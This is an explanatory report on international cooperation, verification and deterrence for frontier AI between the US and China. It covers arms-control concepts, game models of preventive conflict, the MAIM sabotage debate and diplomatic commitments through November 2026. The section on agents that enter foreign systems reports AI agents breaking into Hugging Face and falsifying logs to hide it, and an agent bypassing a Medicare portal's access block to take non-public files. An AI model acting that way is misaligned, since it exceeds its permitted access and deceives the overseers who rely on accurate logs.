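# International cooperation on verification and arms control for frontier AI

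## What is active cooperation on frontier AI, and how does it differ from an absence of incidents?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, analyse documents, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build them. Governments that cooperate actively on frontier AI tell one another what their developers are building, accept limits, let others check that they are complying, work together on shared dangers, or rely on one another's safety tests.

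An absence of incidents is less than active cooperation. Two governments can go several years without using AI to attack each other, while neither knows what the other has built, how well it guards its systems, or whether it would send a warning if something went wrong. From outside, this looks the same as the calm that a working agreement produces. Telling the two apart requires some terms from computing, arms control and peace studies.

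### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, which start out random. Developers feed the model text and other data in small pieces called tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words. The model predicts the next token, and the developers measure the error and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. Further training then rewards it for useful answers, working code and completed tasks. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one.

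Training runs need specialised chips that do many multiplications at once. Companies install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, large buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. The word "compute" covers both the computing work and the chips that do it, and the unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a rule of thumb: six FLOP for every weight and every token. Take a model with one trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data:

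6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 9,500 years to do this, and 40,000 such chips would take about three months.

Inference, or running a trained model to produce outputs, takes far less computation per token than training, roughly two FLOP for every weight. Serving millions of customers still fills whole data centres, but running one copy of the model takes only a small fraction of the chips that trained it. At two bytes each, the weights in the example take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized drive, and whoever holds them can run the model. Because the weights are so easy to copy, an agreement on frontier AI has to cover them as well as the data centres, which are hard to hide.

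Frontier AI systems are both commercial products and military assets. A model that helps a bank find and fix flaws in its software can also help an intruder find them, and a model that plans deliveries for a retailer can plan supplies for an army. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that militaries and national security agencies have been quick to explore using AI. Governments can keep nuclear warheads separate and under guard because warheads have no civilian customers, but they cannot do the same with a model that its developer also sells commercially. An inspector who examines such a model closely may learn trade secrets as well as military ones.

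### The vocabulary of arms control

In arms control, possible adversaries agree to accept limits on military or dual-use capabilities or to disclose information about them. This does not require friendship or disarmament. The New START treaty of 2010, for example, allowed the United States and Russia up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

Verification is how one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases and counted the warheads on individual missiles. States also use their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools, known as national technical means, which need no help from the other side. The political prospects of an AI agreement can depend on its verifiability, which *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) defines as the extent to which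 states can determine whether other states are complying.

Inspectors would check very different things in military machines and frontier models. Under CSET's proposals for machines such as military drones, they would examine only the subsystems that control the use of force, and confirm that no AI can command them. For a frontier model, they would check a computation in a data centre, possibly one that finished months ago. Harack and colleagues nonetheless think data centres are the more promising place to start. They judge that states could verify rules for data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, whereas detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, including weapons, face severe political obstacles.

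A confidence-building measure reduces misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capabilities. The classic example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The AI incident channel with China that the United States announced in September 2026 is another. Threat reduction goes further, with states working together to remove or secure a danger both sides face. In the 1990s, American money and contractors helped Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus dismantle Soviet missiles and guard nuclear material. Mutual recognition, an idea from trade, means that one state accepts another's test results, certificates or audits in place of its own, as American and European regulators do with inspections of medicine factories.

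States bargain over definitions like these. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, have gone on for more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that governments still disagreed about the word "lethal" in 2025. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few that insisted on keeping it. Most states wanted to remove it, partly because they feared it would leave a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. The paper traces such disputes to states' interests in how much a future agreement would cover. "Frontier AI" will be harder to define than "lethal" because a model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next. Negotiators therefore need a quantity that an inspector can measure, such as the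 FLOP in a training run, and a procedure for revising it.

### What peace researchers mean by peace

Peace researchers have long argued over how much an absence of violence is worth. *A working orientation for The Future of Peace* (Anderson, 2026) describes Christian Davenport, Erik Melander and Patrick Regan's survey of 23 influential definitions of peace. The absence of violence was the only element that appeared in nearly all of them. Some also included trust, and others included justice or a way of settling disputes. Anderson illustrates the narrow definition, peace as the absence of violence alone, with the Pax Romana, a real reduction in large-scale violence that rested on conquest and on Rome's capacity to crush any challenge.

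The best-known attempt to say what else peace requires is *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, by the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1969). He defined violence broadly, as whatever causes the gap between what people could attain and what they do attain. By this definition, a death from tuberculosis today involves violence because medicine could prevent it, while the same death in the eighteenth century did not because it was probably unavoidable. Galtung called violence personal, or direct, when it has an identifiable perpetrator, and structural when it has none and lies in the way a society distributes power and resources. He defined negative peace as the absence of personal violence and positive peace as the absence of structural violence, which he equated with social justice. Galtung popularized the distinction, but Martin Luther King had drawn it earlier, according to George Washington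 University's *Negative and Positive Peace Framework*.

Many people use "positive peace" to mean active cooperation between states, and verified AI agreements would count as positive peace in that sense. Galtung used the term similarly in 1964, to mean integration and cooperation. In a note to the 1969 article, he said he had since come to agree with a critic, Herman Schmid, that this took too symmetrical a view of the parties to a conflict. The criticism matters for AI because two leading powers could inspect each other faithfully and, in doing so, help each other stay ahead of everyone else. They would be cooperating, but this might not be positive peace under Galtung's later definition. Below, the term has its 1964 meaning, which is still open to Schmid's objection.

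Galtung's idea of latent violence applies more directly to quiet periods. He wrote that violence is latent when it is absent but a small challenge could easily set it off. He called this an "unstable equilibrium", in which nothing sufficiently protects the existing level of well-being from getting worse.

In *Stable Peace* (1978), the economist Kenneth Boulding asked what a government policy for peace would look like. By his definition, as quoted by Anderson, peace is stable when war has become so unlikely that it "does not really enter into the calculations" of anyone concerned. Because this depends on what people plan for, a long record without war does not prove that peace is stable. Two states may have gone fifty years without fighting and still keep war plans against each other. Vision of Humanity's *Policy Planks for Stable Peace* explains that Boulding saw strength as the ability to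 resist strain, whereas most people would think of the ability to cause it. It compares a peace that rests on force to a lid on a boiling pot, which holds but must get heavier and more expensive as the turmoil grows. For frontier AI, the strain might be a sudden technical lead or an attack of unclear origin, and strength would be whatever lets governments get through such an event without fighting.

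### Four conditions that can lie behind a quiet period

Luck, deterrence, declared restraint and verified cooperation can each produce years without AI-enabled conflict. This fourfold division is this report's own, not Galtung's or Boulding's, and it sorts cases by what keeps the peace and what each party knows about the other. There is precedent for dividing peace into kinds. The political scientist Alexander George (2000) recalled that in 1992 he and the historian Shimon Shamir found the distinction between war and peace too crude for relations between Israel and Egypt. Shamir proposed four kinds of peace, from "adversarial" to "cooperative", and George preferred three: precarious, conditional and stable.

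A period without incidents may be due to luck rather than to anything the parties do. Perhaps no attacker has yet had a good enough model, or an attempt failed for some trivial reason. The parties do not know why nothing has happened, and a quiet record is only weak evidence that they are safe. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-enabled clash is one in ten each year. The probability of five quiet years is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. If the yearly chance is one in a hundred, the probability is about 95 per cent. Five quiet years are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the safer world, and an observer who initially thought the two worlds equally likely should end up about 62 per cent confident of being in the safer one. Even that overstates the evidence, because the calculation assumes a constant risk while the technology changes every few months. A marker of real cooperation has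 to distinguish it from luck much more reliably than a quiet record does.

Deterrence keeps the peace by making each party fear that an attack would bring a response it could not bear. In a version that some strategists propose for AI, each fears that a reckless project would invite sabotage. Each side must know something about the other's power to hurt it, since an unknown threat cannot deter, but it need not know what the other is building or whether it keeps its promises. Galtung was reluctant to call this peace without qualification. He suggested that displaying weapons to constrain an opponent might count as a kind of psychological violence, and he named the balance of power as a doctrine that seeks this effect.

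Deterrence takes constant work, although its defenders can point out that rivals have used it for decades without having to trust each other. RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a Cold War paper on nuclear strategy, argues that deterrence does not follow automatically once both sides have the weapons, and that accidental war is a further problem. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe the theory as assuming that the main danger is a war somebody starts by deliberate calculation. That assumption fits AI imperfectly. In 2026, AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems without any government having decided to attack, so there was no government decision for a threat of retaliation to influence.

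Declared restraint begins when governments say what they will not do. They keep the peace mainly because it remains in their interest, and partly because being caught in a breach would be embarrassing. Each party knows only what the other has said and what its own spies can find out. Making the commitment legally binding changes little. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a vast secret weapons programme. Declarations still have uses. Galtung thought that vague common language could give opponents a sense of shared purpose and prepare the ground for closer ties, and that more precise terms might provoke a conflict because everyone understood them. Much of the diplomacy on AI and security in 2025 had not even reached declared restraint. Bruun and colleagues found that many discussions were still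 about terminology and identifying the main concerns.

Verified cooperation relies on evidence that the parties are keeping specific promises. Each party expects to discover a serious breach early enough to respond, so it has less reason to cheat first out of fear that the other is already cheating. The evidence may be quite narrow, such as how many chips a building holds or whether a certain training run stayed below an agreed size. It does not reveal the other party's intentions, and it may reveal little about the model, since inspectors would probably work under managed access, meaning agreed rules that shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The evidence also covers only what the agreement covers. A state could pass every inspection of its declared data centres and still do something alarming that the negotiators never thought of, without breaking any rule.

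The conditions can overlap. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other throughout the 1970s and 1980s while using satellites to check limits on each other's missiles. Verified cooperation still falls short of stable peace in Boulding's sense. *How Enemies Become Friends*, a book excerpted by the Council on Foreign Relations, describes states in a stable peace as letting down their guard and taking for granted that they will settle disputes peacefully. Such states have little need for inspectors. Canada, for example, does not ask to count American warheads. Governments that ask for inspections are still planning for the possibility that the other side will cheat, and verification lets them cooperate while that suspicion remains.

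## Why could a period without AI-enabled conflict break down?

When governments do not inspect one another, a period without conflict depends partly on what they guess about their rivals. A government might attack because it expects a rival's lead in AI to become permanent, or because it overestimates the progress a rival is hiding. An AI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks on its own, might break into a foreign system without being told to. A terrorist group or smaller state might carry out an attack that two larger powers blame on each other.

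### A lead that could become permanent

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. A small lead could become permanent if AI systems can design better AI systems, because each generation could arrive sooner than the last and a rival that started a few months behind might never catch up. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents do so much of the engineering.

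The leading state may sincerely promise not to abuse its position, but the promise applies only once nobody can enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models it as a game in which State A expects to gain a decisive strategic advantage and State B does not know whether A would exploit it. B observes a signal from A, then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If B holds back, A gains its advantage and either exploits it or leaves B in peace. The model assigns peace a payoff of zero for both states.

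A stripped-down version shows when B attacks. Let *p* be the chance B gives to being exploited, *L* what exploitation would cost it, and *C* the cost of fighting now. B does better by attacking when

p × L > C

If B would lose 100 units from domination and 20 from a war today, it attacks as soon as *p* passes 20 per cent. B could therefore attack a rival that it believes will probably behave well. A's assurances do little to lower *p*, because an aggressive state would offer the same ones. In the full game, A's signal also affects what A would later gain from exploiting its lead, so a signal could persuade B if it meant A would lose heavily from a breach.

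*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why fear of a common disaster might not hold both sides back. Suppose that deploying AGI carries a chance *q* of a catastrophe in which each country loses *D*, whichever deploys first. If no catastrophe follows, the first mover wins a prize *V* and the other gets nothing.

Moving first: (1 − q)V − qD
Letting the rival move first: −qD

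The difference is (1 − q)V, which does not depend on *D*, so each state does better by going first no matter how bad the catastrophe would be. The paper derives this cancellation in a more elaborate model, where states choose when to move, and finds that sharing the prize or making the developer privately liable would weaken the incentive to go first.

The cancellation holds only if the rival will go ahead anyway. If both states could hold back together, each would get roughly zero, which is better than (1 − q)V − qD when the catastrophe is bad enough and likely enough. But neither state will hold back unless it can verify that the other is doing the same.

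Some scholars doubt that the prize is so large. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI could not give a leader high confidence in a disarming first strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers unpredictably and disconnect them from computer networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual strike. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it in. If he is right, a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would have much less to fear, and *L* in the inequality above would be far smaller.

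Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not Fearon is right. He also suggests that China may not want to attack American projects, and could instead let American firms go first, copy what they find and try to put it to better use. Rendall and his colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington risked nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. On this evidence, a preventive war looks unlikely without a prior crisis. Fears of a shift in power would matter more during a confrontation over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

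### Hidden progress and worst-case estimates

Satellite photographs of a data centre do not show how capable the models inside have become. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American developers did on frontier models, and senior officials of two American administrations said they were surprised. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses the case to show that algorithms can matter as much as chips. According to the essay, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence, or they might miss a new model design.

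Governments that are more afraid of missing a dangerous project than of attacking an ordinary one will attack ordinary projects more often. Suppose B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is close to a breakthrough, and a 70 per cent chance that A would exploit one. Then *p* is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 per cent, which is just above the threshold in the earlier example, so B attacks even though it thinks the project is probably ordinary. A can make the same calculation and may decide to strike before B does.

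How long this uncertainty lasts may also matter. Sarah Kreps argues that the drawn-out period before AGI arrives is the dangerous one, and that a faster and more open race could settle expectations. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. Kreps's remedy also requires openness, and competitors have obvious reasons to move fast without being open.

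Uncertainty can also discourage attack. Fearon notes that a commander who cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated his computers will hesitate to begin any complicated operation. He calls this a mild force for peace if both sides are equally exposed. But the commander will hesitate only if he suspects a penetration. Rendall and colleagues worry that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a rival has already compromised its systems, so both sides would expect to win.

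### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, try to turn the temptation to strike early into a source of stability. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. In their account, rivals would answer any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and a state that expected this would not make the bid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the available means, which range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.

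A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state sabotages a rival's project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think the great powers can already carry it out, because the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

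For the threat of sabotage to work, each state must know which activities would provoke it, and its rivals must be able to detect those activities. The rivals must also be able and willing to carry out the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that developers would have to secure their projects well enough to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, yet leave them open enough for rival governments to watch and damage them. To support the arrangement, the proposal includes an agreed ladder of escalation, talks about red lines, verification, and data centres built away from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

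Critics doubt that governments could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. The AI Frontiers essay warns that progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to report in time, and that at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Spying to monitor a rival also looks the same as spying to overtake it, so a government that catches foreign agents inside its leading laboratory will not assume they came only to check on progress.

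A second dispute concerns red lines. Wildeford and Delaney (2025) observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear launch is a clear line and that the other side can see the missiles coming. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for AI at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research and development that runs without human involvement. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that this process might finish within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it takes months or years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if they had better means of verification.

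They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has tested them. But a vague threshold works better when a breach is easy to see, so the comparison with AI is weaker than it looks. Everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas a company can hand its research over to AI systems gradually, and outsiders may not know when it no longer needs human researchers.

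Attribution is a harder problem for Hendrycks and Khoja. Wildeford and Delaney object that a victim may not know who sabotaged it, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who carries it out. But they also expect early, limited sabotage to serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival recognises the sabotage and has some idea who is behind it. If a training run merely fails, the engineers may look for a software fault and start again.

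Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter at all. They argue that a state that halts its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. They also fear premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first point that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. On the second, they say that a race to superintelligence would create the danger of such attacks with or without MAIM, and that MAIM at least offers ways to reduce it. That is a fair reply to anyone who prefers an unregulated race. But these ways are largely transparency and verification, which require at least some cooperation from the other side, so their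 case depends on fear of sabotage persuading governments to accept inspection.

The sharpest disagreement is over how well AI projects should be protected from attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if developers learn to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes will remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks et al. discourage states from hardening their projects so heavily that rivals would see a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite, a more resilient AI industry that could survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Which advice is better depends on whether superintelligence would let one state dominate the others. If it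 would, a project that nobody can disrupt is the most alarming kind. If Fearon is right that it would not, states can tolerate a well-protected foreign project and have little to gain by attacking it.

### Agents that enter foreign systems

No government ordered the intrusions of 2026, which included one at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the company's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to Reuters figures repeated by Voice of America. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test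 would score them.

That incident involved two American companies, but an earlier one, which became public later, crossed a border. On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia as part of a test, which led it to Australian government websites. When the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, blocked its access to some information, the agent bypassed the block and retrieved non-public files.

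The damage was slight. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* records. The delay did more to anger the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and messages tabled in parliament in November:

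| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a mailbox for cybersecurity tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office knows, nine days after the email | 92 |

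OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The extent of the episode also took time to establish. Marles said in September that the agent's contacts with other Australian sites appeared normal, but according to the timeline published after the November release, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

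Australia, an American ally, responded by setting up a taskforce and complaining to OpenAI's chief executive. A Chinese ministry that found an American company's agent in its files during a crisis might respond differently. It would see an unauthorised entry and, if the agent had behaved as those at Hugging Face did, signs that it had tried to hide its actions. The company might say nothing for weeks. Washington might not know what had happened, in which case it could not warn Beijing through their incident channel. If Washington did call the intrusion an accident, Beijing would have to consider that a government would say the same about a deliberate one.

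Such a mistake would probably not cause a war by itself. Mueller sees strong historical evidence that wars start because leaders decide to fight, not by accident. But an intrusion could still affect that decision, because it would raise B's estimate of A's hostility (*p* in the earlier inequality) when B may already be close to its threshold.

### Attacks by third parties

Two governments could manage their rivalry well and still be attacked by someone else. Fearon is more worried about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about AI-armed great powers. States considering using a disease as a weapon have to weigh retaliation and the harm to their own populations. If AI let anyone design and release a deadly infectious agent, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

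A group with no territory offers little to retaliate against, and it may want the great powers to fight. It could route an attack through servers in one country, or use a stolen model from that country's best-known developer, so that the victim blames that country. Rendall and colleagues mention that third parties could use AI for deception and propaganda during a crisis, when officials are short of time. Smaller states may also have reasons to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

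This danger makes deterrence by sabotage riskier, because security weak enough to let in a rival's intelligence service may also let in a skilled criminal group. But rivals can agree to oppose it. Fearon compares it to the spread of nuclear weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union both came to oppose, though he expects AI-assisted biology to be much harder to monitor because so many legitimate scientists would want to use it.

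### How much five quiet years would prove

Suppose that five years pass without an AI-enabled conflict, and that nothing else is known. Let *r* be the chance of conflict in any one year. If *r* is the same every year, and what happens in one year does not affect another, the probability of five quiet years is (1 − r)⁵. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *r* at which so long a quiet run would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

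(1 − r)⁵ = 0.05
r = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Five years without conflict are therefore compatible, by the usual statistical standard, with a yearly chance of conflict as high as 45 per cent. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the chance. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent would take 29 years without conflict, and lowering it to 1 per cent would take about 300.

The annual risk of conflict is unlikely to stay constant while the technology changes so fast. Suppose instead that it starts at 2 per cent and doubles each year as models improve, reaching 32 per cent in the fifth year. The probability of getting through all five years without conflict is still about 49 per cent, but the risk in the sixth year would be 64 per cent. This calculation would overstate the risk if defences improved faster than attacks.

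The risk of conflict in one year also depends on what happened in earlier years. Model weights stolen in one year remain stolen in the next, and a false alarm can leave two governments more suspicious of each other or more willing to talk. Calm years can also affect later ones. Rendall and his co-authors think nuclear deterrence is nearly certain to fail in the long run, but they observe that the absence of nuclear war has led states to behave as if it will always succeed. If governments drew the same lesson from a few years without AI-enabled conflict, they might put off precautions that would have prevented it in later years.

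## What have governments agreed on so far?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control. They had not announced limits on any model, training run or data centre. None of their commitments on AI was a treaty, and none let either government check what the other was doing.

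Some commitments are also better documented than others. Both governments published the September agreement, but the evidence for the broadest commitment, on AI in military decisions, is a television interview.

| Date and place | Commitment | Where it appears | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | None; a first round of talks | Separate readouts | Diplomats and security officials |
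| November 2024, Lima | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | White House announcement of a shared position | Each government, for its own forces |
| May 2026, Beijing | A dialogue on AI | Chinese foreign ministry briefing; American interviews | Nobody named at the time |
| September 2026, Washington | The dialogue, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' published lists | Senior trade officials began the talks; no office named for the channel |
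| November 2026, Shenzhen | Human involvement in military decisions | Interview with the US Treasury Secretary | Nobody named |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's press conference | Nobody named |

### Geneva and Lima

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from technology agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, as it had with climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised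 channel for managing AI risks.

The meeting produced no joint statement, project or set of rules. Both governments called it "constructive", but the US complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and China complained about American export controls on advanced chips. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four participants recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, later said in an interview that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

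Beijing had some reason to suspect that a joint limit on AI was another way to keep China behind, since the United States wanted to discuss the dangers of AI while restricting the chips China needed to build it.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, after Donald Trump had won the US election. The White House said the two leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not make such decisions by itself.

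The Lima statement is a narrow form of declared restraint. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the software that might influence it, such as a model that interprets radar signals or recommends targets. A president who ordered a launch because an AI system had misread a satellite image would still have complied with the statement. Neither leader gave up much by agreeing to it, since a head of state already has reasons to keep that power. The statement is therefore little evidence of whether the two governments would accept a limit on something they wanted to do.

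### The Beijing summit

According to Geopolitechs, Trump's administration showed little interest in reviving the talks after he returned to office, and the two governments' discussions of AI were mostly about chips. The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, but the main American document on the visit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry, soybeans and rare earths.

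China made the official announcement on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from getting the most powerful models. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails. He said they were "a little hard" to propose between competitors, but that he wanted some. The Next Web noted that the two governments had not publicly agreed on what any guardrails would cover.

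According to the same report, the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies shortly before the leaders met to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. None of the chips had shipped yet.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks that Beijing had announced in May began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and has only one sentence on AI. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned talks as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration.

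When trade negotiators handle AI, they can offer concessions on tariffs or chips in exchange for a commitment on AI. But a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks, and trade officials do not normally test models or investigate computer intrusions.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and both record an agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel, for "SI incidents" in the American list and "AI incidents" in the Chinese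 one. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and China expected it "in November 2026".

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a much broader meaning than researchers give the term. According to the White House, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence" for "the applicable emerging technologies". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports, and Chinese government documents still refer to AI.

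This may only be a courtesy to Trump. But a channel for "SI incidents" could cover every kind of AI or only the most capable models, and neither government has said which. Diplomats in the talks on autonomous weapons have had a similar problem, arguing for years over the word "lethal".

The two texts also do not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what they would have to report or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal might qualify for a warning, but neither text mentions the companies that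 would have to report it.

Xinhua's list ends with a promise to conclude a separate memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In an emergency, that memorandum could matter more than the AI channel, because a commander whose systems had failed would want to speak to another commander, whatever the cause of the failure.

Neither leader presented the September agreement as a step towards limits. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) quotes a 24 September post in which Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too. Xi said the same day that AI must always remain under human control. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said the leaders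 had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI together. Along with Bessent's remark in May about non-state actors, this suggests that the two governments find it easiest to agree about dangers from third parties, such as a terrorist with a stolen model, because opposing them requires no concessions from either government.

### Whether the November round took place

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel. He wanted the testing exchange to cover advanced models before their release, and he also put human authority over important decisions on the agenda.

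Those were American expectations. EconoTimes notes that China's public summary did not list testing before release or human authority among the subjects. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Even a successful exchange of testing methods would fall well short of mutual recognition.

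As of 17 November, the governments had announced no separate date for the next round. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count that meeting as the promised exchange. But China's readout does not describe it that way or mention any other session. It is unclear whether the November round took place, a disappointing result for the only commitment in the September texts that had a deadline.

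### Three accounts of Shenzhen

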